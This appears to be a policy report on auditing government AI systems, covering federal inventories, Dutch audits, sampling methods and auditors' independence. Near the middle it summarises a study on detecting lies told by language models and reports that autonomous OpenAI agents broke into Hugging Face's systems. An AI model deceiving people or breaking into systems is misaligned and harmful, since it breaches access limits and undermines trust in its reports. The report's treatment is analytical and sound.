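The SBA's inspector general thought the unlisted fraud pilot met OMB's definition of high-impact AI. SBA managers said it did not, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. They could presumably argue that a flag is only a lead for an investigator and therefore not a principal basis for any decision or action.

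*SBA Widens Palantir Deployment to Hunt Pandemic Loan Fraud* (Smith, 2026) reports that the SBA has suspended more than 150,000 borrowers tied to $10 billion in suspected pandemic fraud. These figures cover the whole crackdown and do not show that a model chose any of the borrowers. But suspensions on this scale make it harder to treat the selection of suspects as a minor administrative step.

The IRS policy, by contrast, counts as high-impact any AI that "informs or influences whether a taxpayer will be subject to audit", as quoted by Money, a personal finance site. The SBA's pilot would almost certainly qualify under that wording, because its flags influence which borrowers are investigated. The IRS policy also provides for a review that can override any official's conclusion that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact. Although both agencies work under the same OMB memorandum, a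 borrower flagged by the SBA's model and a taxpayer flagged by the IRS's could have very different protection.

OPM's August 2026 memo on hiring supports a narrower reading of "high-impact". OPM concluded that four uses of AI are generally not high-impact: writing job announcements, evaluating applicants, checking files before an offer and evaluating hiring metrics (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*). Few people would object to excluding job announcements or hiring metrics, but excluding the evaluation of applicants is harder to accept. Anex-Ries called it the "most striking example" of what is worrying in the memo.

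OPM's case depends on officials reviewing the evidence independently. In the food stamp experiment, caseworkers often failed to do this after seeing a wrong suggestion.

Scott Kupor, OPM's director, argues in the memo that failing to adopt AI may be making federal hiring slower and worse. There is also a reasonable argument that agencies should save the heavy duties for the systems that need them, because officials who label everything high-impact will spend their time documenting harmless tools. OPM also reminds agencies that labeling a tool high-impact does not prohibit it. But oddly, the Labor Department's only high-impact use so far is a program that removes personal information from documents, while an agency that follows OPM can usually leave a program that assesses job applicants out of the high-impact category.

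Agencies were using the same reasoning before OPM wrote it down. According to Anex-Ries, a number of them concluded in their latest inventories that a tool is not high-impact if it does not itself make the decision. Each of these determinations may be defensible, but they make it hard to tell whether an inventory with few high-impact systems reflects cautious use of AI or a lenient reading of the definition of "high-impact".

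A broader definition would not necessarily solve the problem. California's law on state inventories includes high-risk systems that only assist human decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. CalMatters, a Californian news site, reported in 2025 that nearly 200 state bodies had answered the survey and none had declared a high-risk system, although the state's prisons were using scores that predict whether somebody will reoffend. The definition was broad enough to include those scores, but each agency decided for itself whether its systems met it.

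### What has changed since 2022

In *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), Lawrence, Cui and Ho of Stanford University examined how the government carried out two earlier executive orders and the AI in Government Act. Using public information, they could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of the requirements. The true figure was probably somewhat higher, because agencies may have met some requirements without publishing the results, but many of the requirements were to publish something. Nearly half of the agencies they examined had not published an inventory, including some that clearly used machine learning.

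Much has improved since then. Congress put the inventory requirement into statute at the end of 2022, and agencies that ignored the earlier order now publish lists. The lists are also growing. The Treasury's went from 54 uses to 129 in a year, most of them at the IRS and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator. Outsiders can also check compliance in more detail than in 2022, when the Stanford team could often ask only whether a document existed. In 2026, a reporter could see that NASA had not finished one of its reviews and that the Energy Department had changed two labels.

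Agencies still sometimes fail to publish AI inventories, as the SBA's missing ones show. When agencies do publish them, outsiders can now notice gaps but can seldom tell whether an agency has a safeguard that its inventory doesn't list.

### Britain and the global picture

Britain has had similar trouble with a simpler rule. The government made its public register of algorithms mandatory for central departments in 2024. Departments have to describe each tool but do not have to complete anything like OMB's seven practices. The register had only 33 records by January 2025, according to the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who scrutinise public spending. DWP's entry for the advances model is dated December 2025, three and a half years after the department began using it.

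Worldwide, promises on responsible AI are far more common than evidence that governments keep them. Of the 135 governments in the *Global Index on Responsible AI*, 126 have made some commitment. Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a framework was active, and in 45% of such cases in the Global South. The average country scored about 35 out of 100 on the index. These figures cover AI policy in general, including rules for companies and programs to teach people about AI, so they are only a rough guide to how ministries treat their own systems. Looking for "evidence of implementation" is also a much weaker test of compliance than an inspector general's sample.

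Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme, who wrote a foreword to the index, argues that low scores often reflect a shortage of money, technical staff and bargaining power rather than a lack of ambition. The United States has more of all three than almost any other country, so such shortages cannot fully explain its agencies' record.

### Why agencies fall short

Staff shortages are part of that explanation. The Trump administration pushed out nearly 20,000 federal technology, data and telecommunications employees in 2025, according to GovExec's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026). The IRS's chief information officer said the agency had lost about 40% of its IT staff and 80% of its executives. An inspector general's memo put the fall in the agency's IT jobs at 16%, perhaps because it counted a different group or period. Either way, the IRS had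 fewer people to document a growing number of systems.

But workload doesn't fully explain why agencies fell short. NASA and the EPA each had one deployed high-impact use, and neither had finished the required practices for it after a year's notice. Veterans Affairs had 90 and completed the fields for all of them. Veterans Affairs is far larger, and filling in a field takes less time than doing the work well, but an agency that wanted to finish the practices for one system in a year could probably have found the staff.

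Managers' priorities seem to have mattered more. Inspectors at Agriculture attributed the department's failures to its decision to put introducing AI ahead of security and governance. IRS officials agreed that better documents would probably improve decisions about risk, but had not made them a priority. SBA managers said they had concentrated on infrastructure, cloud computing and network reliability. These choices were rational because the White House was pressing agencies to adopt AI quickly, and managers could show their superiors a useful tool, while almost nobody would value a complete file of test results until something went wrong.

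Agriculture also shows how the causes reinforce one another. Rudolf Rojas, the department official who in October called human review untenable, blamed a lack of contract support as well as staff, according to Will. Five months earlier, the department's own inspector general had found most of its AI uses running without authorisation. Rojas was citing a staff shortage as a reason for less human review when the department had not yet built the controls he wanted in its place.

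Unclear definitions would hardly delay an agency that had already accepted that a system was high-impact, but they give a reluctant agency a way to avoid the rules. They also waste conscientious officials' time, as Energy's unnecessary waiver suggests. The IRS's wording on audits shows that an agency can write a clearer trigger for itself without waiting for OMB.

The fourth cause is that agencies face few consequences for failing to comply. The SBA failed to publish an inventory for four years, two of them after Congress had written the duty into statute, and the reported result was a GAO recommendation that it establish policies and procedures for reporting. It is hard to prove that a penalty would have changed this, since no comparable agency faced one. But an official without enough staff to meet every deadline will usually miss the one with the mildest consequences.

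A penalty is not enough if nobody looks for breaches. New York City requires private employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit, and it can fine those that don't. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used a covered tool, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualifies. The city relied mainly on complaints to find offenders. It received two in about two years, according to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems. Few rejected applicants know that a tool screened them, so few know they might have grounds to complain. People flagged by a government fraud model usually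 don't know that a model was involved either.

### What the deadline achieved

The April deadline worked better than these failures suggest. The Labor Department, which had not listed risk levels in its previous inventory, said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. NASA said it had removed uses that did not meet the requirements, Veterans Affairs withdrew four, and the State Department retired a pilot. Without a fixed date and a duty to stop noncompliant uses, officials could have put off these changes for another year.

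Several agencies posted new inventories within days of the deadline or shortly afterwards, which is unlikely to be a coincidence and strengthens the already good argument for deadlines. The withdrawals are stronger evidence than the completed inventory fields, because an agency gives something up when it stops using a system. They are not conclusive, though, since agencies often drop disappointing software and might have dropped some of these tools anyway. The State Department told FedScoop that it had decommissioned none of its AI uses, so it evidently did not see the end of its pilot as a response to the rules.

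Veterans Affairs withdrew only four high-impact uses and kept 90, so about 96% either met the requirements or had entries saying they did. One would expect roughly that share if the department had been careful from the start, or if staff had filled in the fields to save the systems. An inspector could begin to separate the two explanations by picking ten of the 90 at random and asking for the test results, the independent reviewer's comments and the records of appeals.

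## Can an audit show that a safeguard works?

If an inspector picked ten of Veterans Affairs' 90 high-impact uses at random and found every document in order, as many as 22 of the 90 could still have defective documents, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Even a complete file on a diagnostic tool doesn't show that anybody caught the tool's mistakes. An auditor has to test the safeguard itself to find that out.

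Suppose the six-part rule for DWP's advances model were in force. A trained member of staff would have to decide each flagged request and log the decision, and DWP would have to suspend the model if more than 2% of a yearly sample failed. The National Audit Office (NAO) would then check whether DWP had complied.

### Setting the criteria

The auditor starts by turning the rule into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reviewer had completed the required course before the decision and whether the log entry gives a reason specific to this claimant. The auditor also fixes the period, the model version and the list of cases to draw from. The auditor should do all this before seeing the evidence, because otherwise DWP and the auditor could agree, case by case, that each lapse didn't count. Setting criteria is not evidence that the safeguard works, but it limits what every later step can show.

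The best-documented public example comes from the Dutch national audit office, the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer). In 2021 it developed criteria for algorithms, because the government had none, and then applied them to nine algorithms in use. *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) gives the results, and the full report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), describes the method.

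The criteria covered governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management, and all four included ethical questions. The Court chose algorithms that had a large effect on people and seemed likely to have problems, so its results don't describe Dutch government as a whole. At least two auditors rated each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective, relying on documents, interviews and what staff showed them while being interviewed. An ineffective control counted as a high remaining risk unless the context or another measure reduced that risk, and one high risk on an important point was enough to fail an algorithm.

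Three of the nine algorithms passed. One decides whether people are medically fit to drive, one matches traffic fines to number plates, and one checks benefit payments. The other six failed, often on basic matters. Six organisations did not know whether only authorised staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The agency that checks passport photos had outsourced its algorithm on such vague terms that it could not verify whether the software still worked as intended. The police did not check their crime forecasting system for bias.

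A pass meant that the organisation had taken steps against each important risk, not that the Court had measured how often the algorithm was wrong. Most of the nine organisations had never checked for bias, so the Court could not rule it out. An auditor who relies on the agency's own evidence probably could not have concluded anything more.

An auditor also needs to know which systems exist. By October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) had counted 433 AI systems that the Dutch government was using or had tested, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). Agencies had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them, and only 5% were in the public register. In its report on that count, the Court added that agencies have an incentive not to classify a system as high-risk, because high-risk systems face strict duties under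 the EU's AI Act. An auditor who chose systems from the register, or from a list of those the agencies called high-risk, would miss many of the ones that most need an audit.

### Following one case from data to decision

Next, the NAO picks a flagged request and follows it through the process. It compares the data the model received with the claimant's own records, looks up the score and the flagging threshold, and checks how the request reached the reviewer's queue. It then examines what the reviewer opened and decided, and when DWP paid. This is the quickest way to find a missing step or a log field that nobody fills in. It might also show that reviewers can guess which requests the model flagged, perhaps because those requests arrive in batches.

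The auditor has to choose the case, since DWP would naturally offer one that went smoothly. Even then, a single case shows only that the process can work as described.

The Dutch auditors studied one process in this kind of detail, the model that a government agency used to assess businesses' applications for help with fixed costs during the Covid-19 pandemic. The model compared each application with other government data, such as tax returns. It approved low-risk applications automatically, and the money arrived within five days. High-risk applications went to an official with a note on what to look out for, and only an official could reject an application.

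On paper, a human decision protected every rejected business. But the agency had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received, so Algemene Rekenkamer could not tell whether the agency was rejecting the right ones. The experiments on deference to algorithms suggest that the note may also have made officials more likely to find fault. An auditor who checked only the process would have missed both problems.

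### Testing a sample

To learn whether reviewers did their job all year, the NAO needs a random sample of decisions. If a share *p* of all cases lack the required review, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases all had it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5% and *n* at 59, that chance is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. An auditor who finds that all 59 sampled cases had the review can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all cases lack it.

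| Failure rate to rule out | Sample needed with no failures | Sample needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The number of files an auditor needs to check hardly depends on the size of the caseload, as long as the caseload is much larger than the sample. Even for a large caseload, one person could review the 299 files in about 75 hours, at 15 minutes a file.

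The result can still mislead. If DWP flagged 50,000 requests a year (an invented figure, since the department keeps the real one secret), a failure rate just under 5% would leave nearly 2,500 people without a proper review. Failures may also be concentrated in one office, and an office that handles 2% of the cases has a 30% chance of not appearing in a sample of 59. The auditor should therefore take extra cases from small or overworked offices. The sample also has to come from a complete list, so the NAO should first check the log against payment records.

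The rule's 2% limit shows why a drafter should set the sample size together with the threshold. In a sample of 149 cases, three failures are just over 2% and would force DWP to suspend the model. A department with a true failure rate of 1% would get three or more failures by chance about 19% of the time, while one with a true rate of 4% would pass about 6% of the time. A larger sample would make both errors less likely.

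The sample shows whether reviews took place and were recorded correctly, but not whether they were any good. To judge their quality, the auditor would have to plant errors or have a second person decide the same cases without seeing the first decision.

### Querying the model with invented claimants

The auditor can also test the model without waiting for real cases. The usual method is to invent pairs of claimants who are identical except for one characteristic, such as age, and compare their scores. If the scores differ, the model is using age, and DWP can't attribute the difference to anything else about the claimants. Because the claimants are invented, the NAO would not need to know whether they were honest.

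Journalists used this method on a welfare fraud model in Rotterdam, a case that Verma and colleagues also discuss. The city used the model until 2021 to choose benefit recipients for investigation. That year, Rotterdam's municipal audit office warned that the city's algorithms could discriminate. In 2023 the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED went further by testing the model itself, which they had obtained. It used 315 pieces of information about each person. By changing some and holding the rest constant, the journalists found that the model gave higher scores to women, parents and people who spoke little Dutch, among others. The city had already stopped using the model, so these results could not prevent any investigations based on it.

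Paired tests are better at proving that a model uses a characteristic than that it doesn't, because another input may act as a substitute. The auditor would have to vary the substitutes too, and might not think of them all. Invented claimants may also be unrealistic, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years of work history, and a model can produce odd results for people unlike any in its training data. Even a large effect in the test doesn't show how many real people the model harmed.

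### How much access an audit needs

When the NAO sends DWP the details of an invented claimant, it has to trust that the answer comes from the live model. That trust may be enough for a routine audit, but a department with something to hide could send back a more favourable answer than the live model gave.

Auditors distinguish several levels of access. With "black-box" access, they see only the model's inputs and outputs. With somewhat more access, they also see its raw score, and with "white-box" access they can examine its internal calculations. They may also get documents, staff interviews and operational data. Auditors tend to ask for every level, but agencies and suppliers tend to resist the deeper ones.

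Goyal, Cen and Ho simulated three kinds of audit in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) to measure how much each level helps. For each audit, they trained a small neural network to act as the auditor and varied its size, how much of the target model it could see and how many queries it could make. They scored two of the tasks by "area under the curve", which, for a lie-detection test, is the chance that the test rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

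| Audit task | Models audited | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups' average results | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries cut the error by up to 0.10; more access cut it by 0.03 at most |
| Detect answers that really belong to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Output alone stayed at about 0.50, however many queries; the raw score and internal layers added about 0.19 on average |
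| Detect lies by language models | Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 replies with one internal layer (0.92) beat 3,000 replies without any (0.90) |

The first result is encouraging for public auditors, because with enough of a model's outputs they can measure a gap between groups without seeing how the model produced them. DWP's wish to hide its model's architecture from fraudsters is therefore no reason to refuse a fairness test. The second result is a reason not to rely on the department to run the test. If the NAO saw only whether DWP's model flagged each invented claimant, it could not tell whether the department had substituted answers. It should at least ask for the underlying probability, and preferably run the model on its own computers. It would also need evidence that its copy matched the live version, which cryptographic fingerprints could help provide.

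The lie detectors scored 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on, but averaged 0.67 on new types. For one new type, giving the detectors more access to the model's internals made them worse, perhaps because they had learned details specific to the first type. A government that bought such a detector because of its high test score might find that it works much less well on other types of lie.

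The experiments also differ from real audits. The small classifiers had only five inputs, and the simulated auditor learned from thousands of examples that the researchers had labelled as honest or manipulated. Real auditors seldom have known cases of manipulation to learn from. But better methods might do more with the same access, so the results are a minimum for what an auditor could achieve.

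In practice, auditors can get less access than at any level in the study. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. An audit of a ministry under similar limits would provide little evidence that its safeguards work.

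### Measuring outcomes

None of these steps shows whether the model treats real people fairly. For that, the NAO has to compare results between groups. Suppose it wants to know how often the model flags honest claimants, and whether it does so more often in one group than in another. If the true rates are 10% and 12%, the number of people it needs in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

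The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If *p*₁ is 0.10 and *p*₂ is 0.12, each group needs about 3,800 honest claimants.

| Wrongful flags in the two groups | Honest claimants needed in each |
|---|---|
| 10% and 15% | about 680 |
| 10% and 12% | about 3,800 |
| 10% and 11% | about 14,700 |

DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, so it has enough claimants in total. But if a group makes up 5% of them, the auditor would need a sample of about 77,000 people to find 3,800 from that group. If only one claimant in five had answered the equality questions, the auditor would need a sample five times as large, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

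The auditor also needs to know who was honest. Staff decisions do not prove this, because staff can refuse honest people and approve fraudulent requests. With most fraud models, nobody examines the people the model does not flag. DWP is better placed than most agencies because its reviewers also see a control group of other requests. If the department chooses that group at random, the NAO could use it to estimate how much fraud the model misses and how many honest people it would have flagged.

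A statistically significant difference between groups can still fall within an agency's tolerance. DWP's fairness assessment treats ratios between 0.80 and 1.25 as unremarkable. If DWP applied that range to a system that wrongly flagged 12% of one group and 10% of another, a ratio of 1.2, it would not have to explain the difference, even though people in the first group would be wrongly flagged 20% more often.

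The choice of measure matters as much as the sample. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes a bias audit of a national model that scores children's risk in a Latin American country. The model's headline figure was a high area under the curve, 0.94, but the event it predicted was rare, and most of the score came from correctly ranking the many children who were never at risk. At the threshold used for alerts, the model detected only 73% of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families.

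The same auditors found that the model estimated how close a child was to a particular action by the authorities, rather than the child's risk. Such action depends partly on whom the authorities watch, and the model had 40 variables describing mothers. Having information about the mother roughly doubled a child's odds of a high-risk prediction, while having information about the father lowered them. An outcome test that took the authorities' past actions as the truth would not have revealed this problem.

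Errors can also favour the people a system assesses. Dutch government inspectors found that the most serious error in a system for assessing offenders was underestimating their risk of reoffending (DutchNews.nl, 2026). An audit that looked only for wrongful suspicion would have missed this error.

### An employment agency, stage by stage

The most complete recent audit of a public body's outcomes covers Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, which matches job seekers with employers. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from September 2017 to September 2022. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms.

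The audit examined a recruitment process with seven stages. An employer sends in a vacancy, the agency assigns an analyst, and the analyst chooses search terms. TalentClue, a commercial platform, searches the candidates and returns some of them. The analyst draws up a shortlist, and the employer decides. The agency kept no record of the search terms, which filters analysts used, or why they left somebody out. The available filters included sex and age. TalentClue did not reveal to the auditors or the agency how it ranked people. The auditors had therefore established, before calculating any ratios, that nobody could check most of the human decisions.

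The system looked fair when measured from registration to hiring, but the shortlists showed a different pattern. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Candidates or jobs | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs paying under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Jobs paying €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
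| Jobs paying over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

A common American benchmark treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact. The middle salary band fails that benchmark and the highest one passes, though women did noticeably worse than men in both. In 15 of 20 sectors, the agency also matched women to vacancies with lower minimum pay.

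People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce, but none appeared in the data. Either they never registered, searches or employers excluded them, or someone removed them when preparing the dataset. Galdón-Clavell could not tell which, and reasonably counts this uncertainty as a finding.

The audit is strong evidence that a single overall figure can hide large differences, but much weaker evidence about what caused them. The data did not include candidates' skills or experience, and 24% of the records did not give a gender. The same person could also appear in many pairings, so the results are probably less certain than the very small *p*-values imply. Galdón-Clavell presents the differences as signs of possible unfairness and does not blame the platform or the analysts.

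### Reporting without false reassurance

Even a careful audit can mislead if its report claims more than the auditors tested. Instead of writing that "the safeguards are effective", the NAO could write: "We tested 149 randomly chosen refusals from January to June, under version 3 of the model. All had a complete log entry. We did not test whether the refusals were correct."

A reader could easily be too reassured by the Netherlands Court of Audit's latest work on the police. Its *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2026) examined iTrechter, a system that analyses data from sensors such as number-plate cameras. When a car's movements fit a profile of criminal behaviour, the police get a "hit", and officers decide whether to stop the car. The Court checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them well or partly. For example, a public prosecutor has to approve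 each profile beforehand, and no profile may run for more than a year.

But the police team that the Court studied did not track how many of its hits officers followed up, or how many of those stops uncovered anything. The Court noted that a profile can cause officers to stop innocent people, and to check some groups more often than others without good reason. The police had also skipped a privacy assessment that the law requires. The Court reported all of this plainly, but it headed its summary chart with the message that the police control many of the risks well. Somebody who read only the chart would not learn that the system's results are unknown.

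This kind of audit is still useful because it can find problems that an agency can fix. Together, the Dutch audits of 2022 and 2026 found an unmonitored supplier, uncontrolled access and a missing legal assessment. But a minister would be wrong to cite a pass as proof that an algorithm is fair.

Some audits don't reassure the public because the public never sees them. The institutions that commissioned an audit of the Latin American child-risk model received the report in March 2020 and never published it.

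### Why a result expires

An audit result applies to one version of a model over one period. DWP decided to retrain its advances model after finding unequal results by age. The old figures are weak evidence of how the new version performs, since retraining was meant to change them.

The tests differ in how quickly an auditor can repeat them when the model changes. The NAO could send the same invented claimants to a new version in an afternoon. Its sample of logged reviews might remain informative if the review process had not changed, but if the new version flagged twice as many requests, reviewers would have half as long for each. The comparison of outcomes would have to start again, and if a group supplied 400 suitable claimants a month, reaching 3,800 would take nearly ten months. A department that retrained its model every six months would replace each version before the comparison was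 complete.

Running the old and new versions on the same requests before launch could shorten the wait. The auditor would immediately see which people only the new version flagged, but would not know from this which version was right.

Audit results can also become outdated without any change to the model. At Barcelona Activa, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022, with no recorded retraining or reform. An auditor would have given the city very different advice in 2022 than in 2017. Shortlisting rates for both sexes roughly halved over the same period, from 18% to 9%. That alone would have cut the gap to about 3 points, so something else must have changed too, perhaps the mix of candidates or vacancies.

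Galdón-Clavell concludes that agencies should measure fairness continuously and use periodic audits to check those measurements. This makes sense, though firms like Eticas might well sell the service. However, an agency that tests one fair system every month at the 5% level has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it needs a stricter threshold or a rule that alarms are reviewed. Because the agency would be measuring itself, an outsider would still have to check how it did so.

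### Fixed procedures or outcome rules

People who write audit rules disagree about whether to prescribe the procedure or the outcome. A rule can list the questions, calculations and documents that every audit must contain. Alternatively, it can set a required outcome, such as a limit on how much wrongful flags may differ between groups, and let the agency decide how to comply.

Auditors who follow the same fixed procedure should reach similar conclusions, and Parliament can compare ministries. The EUROSAI IT Working Group, a network of European public auditors, describes the Dutch framework as a way to assess algorithms consistently and uniformly. Agencies also know in advance what the auditor will want, so they can prepare the evidence. A fixed list of questions makes it harder for an agency to hire an auditor who asks only easy ones.

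An organisation can complete the audit procedure and change nothing. New York City's hiring law requires employers to publish the ratio between groups' selection rates, but it doesn't require them to drop or repair a tool that does badly. A study of 391 employers found audits from only 18, and 96% of the published audits reported ratios that met the usual benchmark. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them. Galdón-Clavell notes that a later review of 116 published audits called them "incomplete evaluations of algorithmic bias". The law also covers only the automated tool. An audit that compared only overall results for men and women would have passed Barcelona Activa.

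Outcome rules address the harm itself and don't go out of date when the technology changes. But they need data that agencies often lack. A quarter of Barcelona Activa's records did not include gender, DWP could measure only one legally protected characteristic, age, and the Dutch police team did not know what its hits led to. Agencies may have good reasons for not asking people about their religion or ethnic origin, and some people will refuse to answer.

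Auditors can work around some of these gaps. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) used an "unsupervised" bias detection tool, which doesn't need data on anybody's ethnicity. Such tools find clusters of similar people whom a model treats unusually, and the auditor then investigates what the people in a cluster have in common. The results can suggest where to look for bias, but they would not prove that an agency had kept within a legal limit on ethnic disparities.

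An agency can also meet an outcome rule by treating one group worse instead of treating the other better. If DWP's model wrongly flagged 12% of one group and 10% of another, the department could equalise the rates by flagging more honest people in the second group. A rule would therefore need to limit the overall rate as well as the difference. Increases in wrongful flags are also harder to detect in small groups. With only 300 honest claimants from a minority, an agency could probably detect a doubling from 10% to 20%, but would usually miss a rise to 12%.

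The two approaches can and probably should be combined. The most useful procedure for a rule to specify is the outcome test: which groups to compare, how large the sample must be, how to establish who was wrongly flagged, and what to publish when the sample is too small. The rule would also require the agency to start recording whatever data the test needs. DWP, for example, would have to keep its control group, choose it at random and track what happened to every request in it. If an agency reported "too few cases to tell" for several years in a row, the auditor would at least know which data to ask for next.

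## Who can audit the executive, and what happens when the use is secret

An auditor's request for better data achieves little if the agency can refuse it or the president can dismiss the auditor. The law protects some auditors against refusal and dismissal much better than others. The table uses Europe's data protection authorities as the example of independent regulators because the United States has no close equivalent.

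| Auditor | Who appoints and can dismiss them | What they may demand | Expertise | To whom they report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer inside the agency | The agency's managers | Whatever managers share, often including the live system | Often high on that one system | The official who accepts the risk |
| Inspector general | At large agencies, the president, with the Senate's consent to the appointment | All the agency's records, with exceptions for defence and intelligence | Strong on auditing, uneven on AI | The agency's head and Congress |
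| GAO | The president appoints its head from outside or from a list Congress suggests; only Congress can start a removal | Agency records, with exceptions for intelligence | A science and technology team that works across agencies | Congress, and usually the public |
| Data protection authority | The state, for a fixed term; dismissal only for serious misconduct or unfitness | Any personal data or premises it needs | Strong on privacy law, uneven on AI | Parliament, the government and the public |

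An agency's own reviewer usually knows the system best but has the least protection, since the manager who wants to launch it may also decide the reviewer's next promotion. An inspector general or GAO can bypass that manager and report to Congress, but neither can order the agency to change anything.

### Inspectors general after the dismissals

An inspector general can demand any record the agency holds, and the agency's head normally can't stop an audit. But the Secretary of Defense can block one that needs sensitive information about operations or intelligence, and must then explain the decision to Congress.

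On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email. Since 2022 the law has required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal. These dismissals took effect at once, and the emails gave "changing priorities" as the reason. Eight of them sued, including the inspectors general for Defense, Veterans Affairs, Agriculture and the Small Business Administration. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals had broken the law. She did not reinstate anyone, because the president could give Congress notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

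By that reasoning, the law protects an inspector general's job for about a month, during which Congress can object if enough members want to.

The offices kept working after the dismissals. Two of the three critical AI reviews of 2026 came from Agriculture and the SBA, which had both lost their inspector general. Career auditors can evidently still publish awkward findings after their head has gone, but outsiders cannot tell how many audits a cautious successor chooses not to start. The White House can also pressure watchdogs through their funding. In October 2025 OMB withheld funds from the council that trains and coordinates inspectors general, and released some of the money only after senators from the president's party objected.

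### What GAO can demand

The president cannot dismiss GAO's head, the comptroller general, who serves a single 15-year term. GAO also has a legal right to agencies' records. But GAO reported that when it reviewed federal AI requirements in 2025, officials at OMB and the White House science office declined to meet its staff, although the science office sent written comments. The refusals probably did little harm, because the review mostly listed published requirements. They would matter far more in an audit of whether M-25-21 works, because much of the evidence, such as agencies' reports on waivers, goes to OMB.

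GAO can formally demand records and then sue for them. In 2002 it sued for records of Vice President Cheney's energy task force, but a judge ruled that the comptroller general, who heads GAO, had no standing to bring the case. Congress has since strengthened GAO's right to sue. However, OMB's director can still block a suit for records of internal deliberations by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's operations. The director could do this even if GAO were auditing OMB itself.

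Agencies can also ignore GAO's advice. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations on AI to 19 agencies. By July 2025, three agencies had carried out four of them, and the other 16 had carried out none. OMB's change of policy in the meantime may excuse some of the delay, but agencies could have met several of the recommendations with little more than an accurate inventory.

GAO's main advantage is breadth. It has examined 13 AI purchases in depth at four agencies, including Defense, which gives it a basis for comparison that no single inspector general has. In its own AI strategy, GAO (2026) plans to equip its staff to use AI responsibly, which is useful but requires different skills from auditing someone else's AI.

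### Regulators that can give orders

In January 2022 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, ordered the police agency Europol to delete data on people with no established link to crime. Neither GAO nor an inspector general could have given such an order. But that June the EU's legislature amended Europol's founding law so that the agency could keep much of the data.

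The regulator lost to a legislature, but the loss was public and required a vote. An American president who disliked an inspector general's findings could replace the inspector general without a vote.

### Insiders or outsiders

People who favour insiders argue that access matters more than independence. An insider can examine a system before launch, sit beside the reviewers and notice if they tick the "reviewed" box by habit. An outsider arrives months later and may not know what to ask for. DWP's own analysts found that its advances model treated age groups differently, and nobody outside the department had the data to discover this.

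The argument for outside auditors is that insiders often know about a problem and don't act on it. At the Department of Agriculture, most AI uses were running without the required security authorisation. Presumably many employees could see this, but the public learned of it from the inspector general. Outside auditors can also publish their findings, and they have less to lose when a popular project does badly.

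Auditing the executive's use of AI requires both access and independence, and one body seldom has enough of each. It makes sense for insiders to keep the logs and take the measurements, and for outsiders to choose the samples and repeat some of the tests. Outsiders should also be able to interview insiders without the insiders' managers present. This only works if outsiders can see the system, which is much harder when it is secret.

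GAO found in 2022 that the Pentagon's AI inventory left out classified activities. Intelligence agencies' own rules also generally keep GAO from reviewing core intelligence work. GAO can still examine some military AI, and in October 2026 it reported on Pentagon projects that included weapons for recognising targets. Officials said the projects did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

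### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is an executive directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. In the usual American definition, an autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Department of Defense's summary, a weapon must also have proved reliable under realistic conditions, and its users must follow the law of war and their rules of engagement.

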